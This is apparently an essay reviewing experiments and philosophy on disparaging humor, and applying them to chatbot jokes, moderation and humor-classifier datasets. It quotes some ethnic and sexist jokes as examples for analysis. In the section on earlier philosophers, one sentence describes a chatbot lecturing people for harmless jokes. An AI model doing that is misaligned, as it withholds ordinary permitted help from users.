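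A meta-analysis of disparaging humor would probably have few studies to pool. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao (2026) reviewed 34 experiments on humor in media published since 2008, of which seven used disparaging humor and two drew on prejudiced norm theory. They cite meta-analyses of satire and of humor in advertising, but none of disparagement. Their review leaves out work that doesn't count as media research, so it understates how many relevant experiments exist. For now, the release of prejudice is best treated as a plausible effect, probably smaller than the published slopes.

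### Effects on the people joked about

A joke about women might also affect the women who hear it, even if it doesn't change how men behave. Psychologists call this social identity threat. People who are reminded that others look down on their group may feel worse, perform worse or lose interest in roles where the group has a poor reputation. Weber and colleagues tested for both this effect and the release of prejudice in a single preregistered experiment.

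The 384 participants, 154 of them women, each watched a clip, just over a minute long, of the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. In one clip he mocked his girlfriend as oversensitive, and in the other he joked about babies on planes. Participants found the clips about equally funny and equally inappropriate, but rated the one about his girlfriend much more sexist (3.39 versus 1.80 on a five-point scale). Jeselnik's material is harsh in both clips, so general shock is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

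Participants then read about an imaginary task and rated their interest in leading it on a seven-point scale. Women who had watched the sexist clip scored about 0.6 points lower than women who had watched the other clip, while men showed no such drop. The difference among women was just short of statistical significance (p = .052), though the test of whether the clips affected women and men differently was narrowly significant (p = .038). This is weak evidence of a small effect, measured with one question immediately after the clip. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that threat effects are hard to replicate, and that this one may depend on the clip's subject matter, which included rape. The effect may not extend to a joke about women drivers.

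The clips made no detectable difference to benevolent sexism, the seemingly kind belief that women are delicate and need men's protection. This is little evidence against prejudiced norm theory, because the experiment hardly tested it. The theory's earlier support concerned hostile sexism, which Weber and colleagues did not measure. They also did not measure prejudice before the clip, so they couldn't check whether more prejudiced viewers reacted differently. And the theory predicts no change in the attitudes themselves. Thomae and Viki's experiments, which did find effects for hostile sexism, found none for benevolent sexism either.

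Other experiments on women as listeners are consistent with the result on leadership. In *Sexist humor as a trigger of state self-objectification in women* (Ford, Richardson and colleagues, 2015), women but not men became more preoccupied with how their bodies looked after sexist comedy clips. Weber and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiment, in which women did worse on a cognitive test after comedy that relied on the "dumb blonde" stereotype.

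Moderators need to know how prejudiced the audience is if they are worried about released prejudice, and whether any targets will see the joke if they are worried about harm to them. These concerns can lead to different decisions. A joke about Finns in a forum that no Finn reads can't discourage a Finn, but it might embolden someone who dislikes them. In a private chat with a model, the risk may instead be to the target. A woman who asks for a comic sketch about an office, and gets a scatterbrained female manager, is both the target and the only listener. We can only guess whether one such sketch affects her, because the experiments used professional comedy and not text from a chatbot.

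### Memes and the comments below them

On social media, a joke usually appears with other people's reactions to it. Zhang (2025), in *When everyone is laughing at anti-Asian meme*, showed participants memes that disparaged Asians, along with comments that approved or disapproved of the memes. People who saw the memes were more accepting of prejudice against Asians and more inclined to share such material, but their support for Asian minorities did not change significantly. Acceptance of prejudice increased especially among people who already had negative attitudes toward Asians, as prejudiced norm theory predicts.

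People who read approving comments were more accepting of prejudice, more willing to share the memes and less supportive of Asian minorities than people who read disapproving ones. Zhang's comparison doesn't show whether approval did harm, disapproval did good, or both. But it suggests that people learn what others tolerate at least partly from the reactions to a joke. Most of Ford's experiments did not vary those reactions.

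Comments can have this influence even without a joke. *Leave Your Comment Below* (Hsueh, Yogeeswaran and Malinen, 2015) found that reading prejudiced or antiprejudiced comments below an article changed how much prejudice readers themselves expressed.

*When Memes Are Mean* reports an experiment in which White participants objected to anti-Asian memes more often after a commenter of unstated race had objected, but not after an Asian commenter had. Participants who were more supportive of stereotyping were especially accepting when the meme was humorous rather than serious, which gives some independent support to the idea of a humor mindset. *That's not funny* tested how bystanders influence one another and found that other people's anger affected whether participants confronted disparaging humor as prejudice, but other people's amusement did not.

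If these results hold, a model that moderates each post without looking at the replies is missing useful information. The same meme may do more harm when followed by forty laughing replies than by three objections, and removing it after people have objected also removes their objections.

### Whether people take a chatbot's joke as a sign of what others accept

A joke that a chatbot tells in private has no comments below it. Applying Ford's theory to such a joke means considering separately whether the user takes it playfully and whether he learns anything from it about what other people accept.

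The evidence on playfulness suggests that disparaging jokes could release more prejudice when they come from a machine than from a person. In *Types of humor that robots can play*, Tay, Low and colleagues (2016) had a human actor perform racist, sexist and inoffensive jokes, and had a robot mimic the performance. The 58 students found the inoffensive jokes funnier from the actor, but felt less disgust at the disparaging jokes when the robot told them. Perhaps they didn't suspect the robot of hostility, just as Ford's participants may not have suspected women who told sexist jokes. If less disgust means a more playful mindset, the robot's jokes would release more prejudice, but Tay and colleagues did not measure prejudice or tolerance, and a robot that gestures on a stage is quite unlike text on a screen.

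Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, found that people rated written jokes equally funny whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human. When people had to guess the source, they attributed the jokes they liked least to AI. So an AI label alone probably doesn't stop people from taking a joke playfully.

People may still object on reflection. In interviews reported in *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, participants enjoyed jokes the AI made about itself, such as "My dream is just 404 not found", and accepted some teasing about human weaknesses. They rejected jokes about whole social groups and worried that an AI would repeat stereotypes from its training data. This is consistent with the robot experiment, because someone can feel little disgust at a joke and still think a machine shouldn't tell it.

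Whether a chatbot can signal a norm is much less clear. Ford's theory, as he sums it up in The Conversation, depends on the fear of criticism from other people. A chatbot is not one of the user's coworkers, for example, and its joke about women drivers is no evidence of how they would react to one.

On the other hand, people do seem to take norms from sources that will never criticize them. Hegarty, Stewart and colleagues studied British men's magazines as a source of sexist norms, and cite an experiment in which Italian men who had seen television clips that portrayed women as objects were more likely to send sexist jokes to a woman online. A chatbot might even carry more authority than a magazine. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models predicted what people in general consider appropriate better than individual people did.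 Most users also know that companies train their models to avoid offense, so a user who gets a joke about Muslims from a chatbot could reasonably conclude that a cautious company considers such jokes acceptable. Nobody has shown that users draw this conclusion, though, and a user who had to coax the joke out of the model might conclude the opposite.

Related experiments on AI as a source of bias offer limited help. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) showed 122 Spanish speakers stereotyped statements about men and women taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Telling participants that some of the statements came from AI did not change how much they agreed with them. The test was weak because participants didn't know which statements these were, but it gives no sign that people discount a stereotype because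 a machine produced it.

Another experiment, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), comes closer to testing norms, though it doesn't involve prejudice. Participants judged how appropriate it was to share various amounts of money with a stranger. They considered the same split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the choice, although they rated the model's choices as somewhat less appropriate overall. So people can hold a machine to a human norm, but this doesn't show that they learn the norm from it.

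No published experiment seems to have had an AI tell disparaging jokes and then measured how listeners judged discrimination, so arguments for or against extending Ford's theory to chatbots rely on inference.

### A private chat and the people outside it

A private chat has no group whose norms could shift. A man alone with a chatbot has little reason to hide a prejudice against women, so a joke can do little to release it during the chat. The joke could matter only if its effect lasted until he was with other people, and the theory makes no prediction about whether it would.

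Private jokes are not necessarily harmless, since many of Ford's participants were also alone. But the researchers had them imagine colleagues telling the jokes. A chatbot comes closest to this design when it writes a scene in which likable coworkers trade sexist jokes and nobody minds. By Ford's logic, such a scene might affect a prejudiced reader more than the same jokes in a numbered list.

The theory applies most directly when the user shares the joke with other people. If he pastes it into his team's group chat, his colleagues hear it from him, and it has the same consequences as any other joke by a colleague. The evidence from human speakers applies here as well as it does anywhere, regardless of who wrote the joke. A model can sometimes predict that the user will share it, for example when he mentions a toast or a newsletter.

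A chatbot also reacts to jokes that users tell it. If a user types a joke about immigrants, a reply calling it hilarious is a little like an approving comment in Zhang's experiment, and a reply calling it a bit unfair to immigrants is more like a disapproving one. If comments have more influence than the jokes above them, these replies may matter more than what the model writes on request, though nobody has tested whether a model's approval influences users as a stranger's does.

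### Users who choose the joke, and the number of them

In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to read sexist jokes, whereas chatbot users choose to read them by asking. In the equation used earlier for Ford's experiments, the effect of a joke on one listener is b + d × prejudice. Prejudice is measured here in standard deviations from the participants' average, so b is the effect on the average participant. If b is zero and d is 0.3, the jokes have no effect on average in the experiment. But if the people who ask a chatbot for such jokes are one standard deviation more prejudiced than the participants were, the average effect on them is 0.3.

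That calculation assumes that people who ask for a joke react like equally prejudiced people who came across it by chance, and they may not. Someone who requests jokes about women already thinks such jokes are acceptable, so he learns less from getting them. A refusal might affect him more than the joke would, either by signaling disapproval or by annoying him. Many users who ask also aren't prejudiced. A Finn who wants material about Finns for his birthday speech asks for much the same thing as someone who dislikes Finns, and the average effect on everyone who asks depends on how many of each there are. No experiment on disparagement humor described here let participants choose what they were shown.

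The number of users matters because a tiny effect can add up. If one listener in 10,000 treated a colleague worse after hearing a joke, a comedian with an audience of 500 would have about a 5% chance of causing one such incident, while a chatbot that told the joke to ten million people would cause about a thousand. But an experiment with 270 people can't distinguish an effect that small from no effect, so neither Ford's results nor the failed replications can establish whether those incidents would happen. The size of the audience is therefore a reason for caution only to someone who already thinks the effect is real.

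Separate private chats also don't combine in the way the theory would need. When a thousand people laugh in one hall, they can hear each other, and each learns something about the rest. If they each got the same joke on their phones instead, they would learn nothing about each other unless they talked about it.

There is better evidence that AI can spread bias in other ways. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with a biased AI amplified people's own biases significantly more than interacting with other people. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 participants on stereotyped pictures from image generators, and concluded that such pictures can affect people's automatic associations. Neither project used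 jokes. Their findings matter most for stereotypes a model includes when nobody has asked about a group, such as the stingy accountant in an office sketch, because a user who sees the same stereotype in many sketches may come to expect it even if they never laugh at it.

At scale, one model also serves places with different norms. Ford's theory predicts the most harm to groups whose standing is unsettled, and those groups vary from country to country. Models are poor at judging such differences, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). A developer who relied on a model to judge which groups are safe to joke about would therefore tend to get similar answers for Santiago and Helsinki, even if people in one city openly despise a group that people in the other have only recently begun to accept.

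## Philosophical arguments about when a joke is wrong

Suppose a perfect experiment showed that jokes about Finns never lead anyone to treat a Finn worse. Some people would still object, because they think it is wrong in itself to insult Finns or to enjoy looking down on them. No experiment can show whether these people are right. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a joke is wrong because of the attitude behind it, what the teller does by telling it, or the harm that follows.

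Earlier philosophers mostly worried about laughter in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato thought that audiences at comedies take malicious pleasure in other people's ignorance of themselves, and he wanted to forbid comic poets from ridiculing any citizen. Aristotle described joking as a kind of abuse and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought people should ideally joke without causing pain. Thomas Aquinas, by contrast, considered it a vice never to say anything amusing and to be grumpy with people who do. A chatbot that lectures people for harmless jokes has much the same fault.

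### Whether laughing at a joke means agreeing with it

Ronald de Sousa made the boldest claim about attitudes in "When Is It Wrong to Laugh?" His main example is a joke about rape. Gaut (1998), in *Just Joking*, and Benatar, in *Taking Humour (Ethics) Seriously, But Not Too Seriously*, both dispute his argument.

1. Some jokes rest on a prejudiced assumption, and a listener finds them funny only if he shares it.
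2. Nobody can adopt such an attitude just for the length of a joke. A person either has it or doesn't.
3. So anyone who finds the joke funny has the attitude, and if the attitude is sexist, his amusement shows that he is sexist.

De Sousa claims that people must share a joke's assumption to find it funny, and he asks readers to confirm this by introspection. Benatar answers that many honest people who introspect find that they enjoy jokes about stereotypes they reject. A defender of de Sousa could point out that a joke about a stingy Scot is less funny when told about an Englishman, even if the teller says beforehand that this Englishman is stingy. The defender could take this as evidence that listeners believe the stereotype about Scots. Benatar disagrees, because listeners can recognize a stereotype without believing it. They have met it many times, so it comes to mind without any announcement,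 and that may be enough to make the joke funny.

Gaut rejects de Sousa's claim that nobody can adopt an attitude temporarily. People can imagine how the world looks to a desperate person or a maniac, and Gaut thinks that imagining an attitude is sometimes enough to find a joke funny. De Sousa himself admitted that anthropologists might enjoy the jokes of the people they study without sharing their attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument.

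De Sousa's defenders could argue that people who say they reject the stereotype are prejudiced without knowing it. Benatar replies that if people know their own minds so badly, de Sousa can't rely on introspection either. De Sousa's defenders would also have to show that the hidden prejudice caused the laugh. Goldstein (1995), in *Humor and Harm*, doubts that an experiment could settle the matter, because if someone with no other sign of sexism laughed at a sexist joke, they could treat the laugh itself as the sign. People high in hostile sexism do enjoy sexist jokes more on average, but many other people could still be laughing for innocent reasons, which de Sousa's argument rules out.

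Gaut agrees that people let their guard down around humor, and that some discover from their own laughter that they hold a view they would have denied. Laughing at a disparaging joke is therefore still some evidence of prejudice, but not much when we know nothing else about the person.

Merrie Bergmann defended a related view in *How Many Feminists Does It Take To Make A Joke?* (1986). She defined sexist humor as humor that presupposes sexist beliefs, attitudes or norms and depends on them to be funny. She thought the usual argument against such humor explained why it feels offensive but not why the people who tell and enjoy it are responsible for the offense, which she wanted to explain.

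It is often hard to tell whether a joke depends on the sexist belief. Goldstein tests this by changing whom the joke is about. In one of his examples, a husband tells his wife that women take everything personally, and she answers indignantly, "I don't." Two men could have the same exchange and it would still be funny, though Goldstein admits it would be less funny. Philips (1984), in *Racist Acts and Racist Humor*, used a similar substitution but reached the opposite conclusion. Many Polish jokes stop being funny when the teller replaces the Poles with morons, so he thought the put-down of Poles was part of the pleasure. Both may be right about their own examples. But substitution can only show what could be funny in a joke, not which part a particular listener is laughing at.

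Other attitude accounts concern the teller rather than the listener. Jorge Garcia argued that racism is at heart ill will toward people because of their race, or a failure to care about them enough. Anderson tests this with the example of a woman who has just moved from South Korea to the United States. To fit in at her new job, she tells the only jokes she knows, which are about Black people and come from television at home. If she bears Black people no ill will and cares about them enough, her jokes are not racist on Garcia's account. Anderson objects that this account ignores the jokes' effect on the people they are about. He also hesitates to put her in the same category as a bigot, and argues that philosophers need more options than "racist" and "not racist."

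### What the teller does by telling it

Philips judged the act of telling a joke separately from the person who tells it. *Offensive (Racist, Sexist….) Acts, Offensive Humor* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on his article, uses the example of Josh, who tells a Polish joke to break the ice at a party and doesn't believe the stereotype in it. It would be unfair to call Josh a racist, but Philips thought that telling the joke might still be wrong, because decent people sometimes do bad things.

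He defines a "basic racist act" as one done to harm someone because of that person's ethnic group, or one that "can reasonably be expected to mistreat" someone because of it, whatever the intention. Mistreatment includes insult, ridicule and humiliation. Some jokes can reasonably be expected to insult or ridicule members of a group, so telling them is a racist act even if the teller has no prejudice. The teller is not excused if nobody happens to be hurt.

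According to the MIT notes, Philips thought a joke could be racist in three ways. It can insult or ridicule members of a victimized group, promote beliefs that people use to justify mistreating them, or create "a community of feeling" against them. Friends who laugh together at a joke about immigrants may feel closer to each other and more distant from immigrants without forming any new belief. Ford's theory doesn't require anyone's opinion to change either.

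Richter Reed, whose objection Anderson reports, asks us to imagine all the world's racists living on an island of their own, where they can't mistreat the people they despise. If one of them tells a joke about Mexicans, the joke still seems racist. Philips could answer that ridiculing people behind their backs is a way of mistreating them. But then the wrong would not depend on anything that happens to Mexicans, and it would be hard to say what it consists of except the islanders' contempt, which is what attitude accounts condemn.

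The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the opposite complaint, that Philips condemns too much. He classed Polish jokes as racist, although the Americans who told them in the 1960s mostly felt no hostility toward Poles. In one of these jokes, a Polish astronaut plans to fly to the sun and isn't worried about the heat, because "I'll go at night." A listener can enjoy this without believing that Poles are stupid, just as he can enjoy it without believing that Poland has a space program. That is a good reply to de Sousa but a weaker one to Philips, who never claimed that the teller or listener had to believe anything. Philips's test is whether a Pole who was present could reasonably feel ridiculed. According to the MIT notes, he thought that if a group minds how others portray it, those others owe it some sensitivity unless they have an overriding reason to continue.

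### Counting the harm

Benatar accepts that a joke can be wrong because it expresses a fault in the teller, but most of his argument is about effects. In earlier work that Anderson summarizes, Benatar held that humor is immoral when the teller intends harm or could reasonably expect it, and the harm is wrongfully inflicted. The last condition matters because some people deserve to be laughed at. People in Zimbabwe told jokes about President Robert Mugabe even though ridiculing him was a crime. The jokes may well have hurt his feelings, but he had no moral grounds for complaint.

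Benatar thinks that critics of humor overlook its benefits, which include giving pleasure, easing anxiety, and making criticism easier to hear. A joke can also use a stereotype to make fun of the people who believe it. In one he discusses, two Jewish friends see a church offering $100 to anyone who converts, and agree that one of them will convert and split the money with the other. When the convert comes out, his friend asks for his half, and the convert replies, "Is that all you people think about?" Listeners have to know the stereotype about Jews and money to follow the joke, but it makes fun of the convert for believing it.

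Benatar gives little weight to offense. He argues that if offending someone were enough to make a joke wrong, the most easily offended person in any audience would have a veto. The teller and a listener could also wrong each other, the teller by telling the joke and the listener by reacting with a humorlessness that the teller finds offensive. Benatar still thinks it is wrong to tell crude jokes to prudes if doing so achieves nothing except their embarrassment.

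Judging jokes by their effects requires knowing what those effects are. Goldstein quotes a scholar who surveyed ethnic humor around the world and compared jokes to thermometers rather than thermostats, because they record a society's prejudices without regulating them. Ford's experiments suggest that jokes do have a small effect on how prejudiced listeners behave, but the evidence is too weak to say how much. For most mild jokes, someone who cares only about measurable harm is therefore weighing a small, certain benefit against a harm that may not exist.

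Philosophers also disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose three friends share a joke about another racial group and never repeat it. Benatar argues that people have an interest in others' respect, so thinking badly of them harms them even if they never find out. Anderson doubts that people are owed a good opinion that makes no material difference to their lives. If Benatar is right, no experiment could show that a joke is harmless, because the harm would be complete as soon as a listener thought less of the group.

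Ted Cohen doubted that any theory could do what these philosophers want. He disliked certain jokes about Black people, but thought that to condemn them properly he would have to produce a moral theory and show that it implied the jokes were bad. "I think it can't be done," he wrote. As Anderson reads him, people may keep condemning such jokes in moral terms without a theory. That may be enough for a guest at a party, but it is less help to a developer, who needs rules that also cover new jokes.

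### Whether a moral flaw makes a joke less funny

People who object to a joke often say that it isn't funny, which is a different complaint from saying that it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about how a joke's moral faults affect how funny it is. Gaut distinguishes four positions on this question for cases where the teller uses the joke's content to show a morally bad attitude.

- Moralism: the joke isn't funny.
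- Ethicism: the attitude counts against the joke's funniness, but the joke may still be funny for other reasons.
- Amoralism: the attitude makes no difference to how funny the joke is.
- Immoralism: the attitude makes the joke funnier.

Gaut defends ethicism, the view that a joke's ethical flaws make it less funny. He starts from the idea that "funny" means deserving amusement, not merely causing it. The ancient Romans may have laughed at the sight of animals tearing slaves apart, but he denies that it was funny. So a contemptuous attitude can count against a joke even when people laugh at it. Gaut doesn't accept moralism, the view that such a flaw stops a joke from being funny at all, because a bigot's joke about the Irish might contain a pun clever enough to keep it somewhat funny.

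The obvious objection is that many jokes seem better for being cruel. The British politician Denis Healey compared an attack by his opponent Geoffrey Howe to "being savaged by a dead sheep." Gaut replies that people enjoy the remark's accuracy, because Howe really had attacked him feebly, and was thick-skinned enough to take the answer. If it had deeply wounded Howe, it would have been a worse joke. Gaut also argues that a good attitude can improve a joke. The Black British comedian Lenny Henry said he would happily take the thousand pounds that Enoch Powell wanted to pay Black people to go home, since "it only costs me 20p on the bus." The line is funny because it answers Powell's racism.

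Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson think that arguments of this kind can commit what they call the moralistic fallacy, which is to infer that something isn't funny because it would be wrong to be amused by it. A joke told at a funeral, for example, may still be funny even if it would be wrong to be amused by it there. Gaut seems open to this charge because he needs "deserves amusement" to include moral desert, which D'Arms and Jacobson would say is separate from being funny. *Against the Moralistic Fallacy* (2012) disputes their view that this is a fallacy.

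Immoralists go further and claim that a moral flaw can make a joke funnier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Conor Kianpour, who argues that a moral defect always makes a joke aesthetically better, and Aaron Smuts, who argues that immoral elements never make anything more amusing. According to an essay published by LSE, immorality could also spoil some jokes and improve others, and Sharadin defends a view of this sort, called comic pluralism. The difficulty for immoralists is showing that a joke is funny because of its moral flaw and not despite it. Steinert tries to do this by treating amusement as a compound mental state that the flaw can help cause.

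David Shoemaker, who wrote *Wisecracks* (2024), also thinks that meanness can be what makes a remark funny. In a conversation published by The Philosopher, he says the same of cruelty, deception and the use of stereotypes. He doesn't conclude that such remarks are acceptable. According to The Irish Rover, a student newspaper that reported on one of his talks, he thinks people have to weigh moral reasons against comic ones and may find a joke both funny and too offensive.

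If Gaut is right, training a model to avoid contempt removes a flaw from its jokes, but if Shoemaker is right, it will sometimes make a joke less funny. A developer who wants the model to write good comedy would then have to decide how much of that loss to accept. Asking raters which jokes are funny won't settle the disagreement, because raters report what amused them, and Gaut distinguishes that from what deserves to amuse.

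### Standing, and punching up or down

Many people think some speakers have the standing to tell a joke that others should not tell. In *Jokes about disability aren't taboo. But here's who shouldn't be telling them*, the writer smith applied this idea to the comedians Shane Gillis and Dave Chappelle and accused both of punching down. Gaut's account explains why it might matter who is speaking, since the same words can express different attitudes. Jews who joke about themselves sometimes use the same stereotypes as antisemites, but their jokes show self-deprecation or mock the stereotype.

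Benatar agrees that the teller's identity matters but rejects the rule that only members of a group may joke about it. Some members have absorbed the prejudice against their own group, and their jokes may express it as fully as an outsider's. Outsiders can be free of the prejudice, and their listeners may know them well enough to be sure of it. A best man doesn't need to be Finnish to tease a Finnish groom. At a roast, the target has also agreed to the insults and usually gets a turn to reply.

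Shoemaker writes about wisecracks, which are remarks made in conversation rather than prepared jokes that anyone could tell. Much of the mockery he discusses takes place among people who know each other. Gimbel (2024), reviewing the book, describes him as seeking a middle way between prigs, who forbid too much, and buffoons, who permit too much. A tolerant view is easiest to defend for teasing between friends, because the target can answer back and the teller will find out if it hurt, neither of which is true of a joke posted online about a whole nationality.

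The argument against punching down is that people in weaker groups have more to lose from ridicule and fewer ways to answer it, so a joke at their expense is likely to do more harm than the same joke about a stronger group. Benatar thinks there is some truth in this but objects to a fixed ranking of groups. He writes that jokes about white people might be more dangerous in Zimbabwe than in Sweden, and that jokes about male nurses may do more damage than jokes about female doctors.

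Ranking groups by power has other problems. Everyone belongs to several groups at once, so a joke by a poor man about a rich woman punches up by wealth and down by sex. Many jokes punch neither up nor down. The sociologist Christie Davies, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that jokes about stupid foreigners usually target people quite similar to those who tell them. And Ford's theory predicts the most harm to groups whose acceptance is unsettled, which may not be the groups with the least power.

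People can also interpret a ranking in their own favor. Shoemaker complains that people laugh at wisecracks about their political opponents but find the same joke unfunny when it is about their own side. If each side thinks the other has more power, both can say they are punching up. Someone who knows little about an audience may still do well to be more careful with jokes about vulnerable groups. But this is a guess about who is likely to be hurt, and better information about the audience should replace it.

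### A speaker whose attitudes nobody knows

Philips, Gaut and the others wrote about human tellers, so applying their arguments to a language model requires inference. The attitude accounts are the hardest to apply. For Gaut, a speaker manifests an attitude only if they have it and give evidence of it. A model without attitudes therefore can't manifest contempt for Finns, and if a model does have attitudes, its jokes are poor evidence of them because it learned to write like millions of people with different opinions.

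The model's users and developers do have attitudes. A user who asks for jokes about Germans in order to humble a new German coworker has shown some ill will, and a developer who doesn't care what its product says about an ethnic group may be guilty of the disregard that Garcia describes. But most requests for a joke contain no sign of a motive.

For jokes with no known teller, Gaut suggests considering the "implicit utterer," the person we would reasonably suppose to be speaking if we knew nothing about the actual speaker. A moderation model can apply this idea without having attitudes of its own, by estimating what sort of person would most likely write the text. But Gaut meant us to set this estimate aside once we learn who is speaking and why. A model given only the text lacks this information, so it judges a Finn's joke about Finns as if a stranger had told it.

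Under Anderson's scheme, a joke that relies on a racial stereotype is merely racial only if the speaker aims to subvert the stereotype. If a model has no aims, every such joke it tells is at least insensitive, even a satire of racism that it repeats word for word from a great comedian. One way to avoid this odd result is to consider the aim of the user who asked for the satire.

Philips's account works better because it requires only a reasonable expectation of mistreatment. In a footnote, he imagines an adolescent whose whole community is racist and who has had little chance to learn better. We might not blame her for her beliefs, he writes, but we may still condemn the actions they lead to. The newcomer from South Korea is similar because she repeats what she has heard without knowing its history. Likewise, we can object to a model's sketch that makes the accountant stingy because of his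 nationality, without first deciding whether the model is to blame for anything.

Still, there are fewer opportunities to mistreat someone with a joke in a private chat than at a party. The joke can insult a member of the group if the user belongs to it or passes the joke on. If the chatbot joins in with a user's jokes about immigrants, this might also create something like a community of feeling, though nobody knows whether users experience the chatbot as company. A single joke seems unlikely to teach the user a new stereotype, since there is little evidence that jokes do this.

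An account based on harm doesn't require a speaker, so it is the easiest to apply to a model, but it is also the hardest to apply well. Benatar wants people to judge each telling in its own context, while a developer's rule covers millions of tellings, most of them in contexts the developer will never see. The rule's effects include both denying the Finnish comedian his routine and sparing the coworker a nasty remark. It could therefore be right for the developer to allow a joke that would be wrong for a particular user to tell, if most people who ask for it will use it kindly.

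A rule that only insiders may joke about a group would bar a model from almost all such jokes, because it belongs to no nationality, sex or religion. If the user counts as the teller, his membership matters instead, but the model can't verify it. A joke about passengers' nationalities from an airline's chatbot almost always punches down, because it comes from a large company, but the same joke told by a Finnish immigrant may not. If a Finnish user asks a model to roast him, his consent covers jokes about his cooking and haircut, but not jokes about Finns in general, because other Finns haven't consented.

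Who counts as the teller of a chatbot's joke may vary from case to case, because the user, the developer and the business that runs the chatbot control different things. A user who asks for a joke about Finns and reads it out at a wedding has chosen the subject, the audience and the moment. To the guests, he is the teller, and the model is more like a ghostwriter. If a user asks for an office sketch without mentioning nationality and the model adds a stingy foreigner, the developer is a better candidate, since it trained the model and can test what the model tends to write. When an airline's chatbot jokes with customers, the airline has put its name to the joke, much as an employer does with a joke in its newsletter.

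A human ghostwriter is partly responsible for what he writes. He might refuse to write a cruel speech, but more often he would ask who will hear it. An AI system can also ask the user who the audience is. The answer would help in applying almost every account here, because it bears on what the user intends, whom the joke might insult and how likely it is to do harm.

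## How audiences rate the same joke, and what classifiers learn from the ratings

Philosophers disagree about whether people have special standing to joke about their own group, but audiences tend to react as if group members do. Thai, Borgella and Sanchez tested this in three studies in *It's Only Funny If We Say It*. They started from the intergroup sensitivity effect, people's tendency to accept criticism of a group more readily from a member than from an outsider. Many Americans, for example, complain freely about their country but dislike hearing a foreigner do it.

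In the first study, participants saw an invented Facebook profile of a gay or a straight man who had posted a joke that either did or didn't disparage gay people. They found the disparaging joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable from the gay man. In the second study, a White, Black or Asian man had posted a joke about Asian people, and participants responded to it most favorably when he was Asian. They seem to have cared more about whether he was an insider than about whether he was punching up or down, since belonging to another minority apparently wasn't enough. In the third study, the researchers asked how acceptable it was for members of various groups to joke about their own group or about others. Participants again favored insiders, whether the jokes were about gender, race or sexual orientation.

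In The Conversation's *Was that joke funny or offensive*, Thai and Borgella apply these results to two comedians whom the American show *Saturday Night Live* hired at the same time. Shane Gillis lost the job a week later over jokes about Asian and gay people. Bowen Yang, who is Asian and gay and also jokes about both groups, kept his job. The two men told different jokes, so their case proves little, but the studies varied only the teller.

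Thai and Borgella suggest two explanations. Listeners may assume that a joke teller wouldn't want to harm his own group, and so hear affection or satire where they would hear contempt from an outsider. Or they may let insiders tell such jokes whatever their motives. An outsider with obviously friendly intentions, like the best man at the Finnish groom's wedding, should be judged nearly as leniently if the first explanation is right, but his intentions won't help him if the second is. The conference abstract and the article both report the direction of the results without effect sizes, so they don't show whether having an insider tell a bad joke makes it acceptable or only slightly less bad.

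### The same joke about a different group

In *Est-ce vraiment « juste une blague »*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, Facca (2023) tested the same jokes with different targets. The seven experiments, with 1,437 participants, used stereotypes that French people apply to more than one group. Jokes about dishonesty were about either politicians or people of North African origin, and jokes about stupidity were about either men or women. Facca concludes that the target affected ratings more than either the particular joke or whether the participant belonged to the target group.

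Participants found the joke funnier and more acceptable the more prejudiced they were against its target and the more they believed the stereotype. Facca takes this as further evidence that racist or sexist humor is never "just a joke." But Facca, like de Sousa, overlooks people who laugh for innocent reasons.

Some other research does find that listeners' own group membership affects their ratings. Kant and Norman cite a study in which both men and women found sexist jokes funnier when the jokes were about the other sex. A mostly male staff asked to check a company's jokes about women will therefore probably rate them generously, even if nobody on the staff is hostile to women.

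### Icebreakers and misunderstood satire

Jokes about race can also let people talk about a subject they would otherwise avoid. *Cracking wise to break the ice* (Borgella, Howard and Maddox, 2019) reviews research on why conversations between White people and members of racial minorities are often tense. White people worry about seeming prejudiced, and members of minorities worry about meeting prejudice. In one experiment, pairs of one Black and one White person solved a problem together. They took longer when the White person privately held negative feelings but wanted to appear fair than when the White person was openly prejudiced. If a joke relaxed both people, they might talk more easily.

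The evidence for the tension is much better than the evidence that jokes about race relieve it. Borgella and colleagues point to benefits of humor in schools, sports and cancer wards, but those benefits come from humor in general. A joke about race might relax one person in the conversation and confirm the other's fears. The review's main examples are minority comedians, such as Russell Peters and Marlon Wayans, who joke about their own groups. Even if they put mixed audiences at ease, a White colleague or a chatbot telling the same jokes might not.

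Satire can also misfire, as *All in the Family* did with its more prejudiced viewers. In *Subversive or sexist*, Coolidge notes the same risk for humor that challenges sexist beliefs. Facca cites Saucier and colleagues (2018) for the related point that the effects of disparagement humor depend on how people perceive it. A satire of racism may affect a listener the way an ordinary racist joke would if he takes it as one.

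A comedian might try to prevent this by exaggerating the stereotype until nobody could take it seriously. In a thesis on stereotype humor, Langley found that exaggeration made people rate jokes as more subversive but also more offensive. People rated jokes about marginalized groups (Asian or Hispanic) as less subversive, less funny and more offensive. Satire about marginalized groups may therefore be the hardest kind to get across, although it is often the kind satirists most want to write.

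### How twenty opinions become a label

Developers train humor classifiers on ratings like these, but usually leave out who told the joke. One well-documented example is HaHackathon, a 2021 competition in which teams of researchers built systems to predict how people would rate short English texts. In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) describe how they made the competition's dataset of 10,000 texts.

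The researchers took 8,000 texts from Twitter and 2,000 from a collection of short jokes. To find offensive material, they searched the jokes for words connected with common targets of hate speech, such as nationalities, religions and disabilities. The group was the butt of half the jokes they picked and was only mentioned in the other half. They also added tweets from organizations that support these groups. A system that labeled every text containing the word "Muslim" as offensive would therefore make many mistakes.

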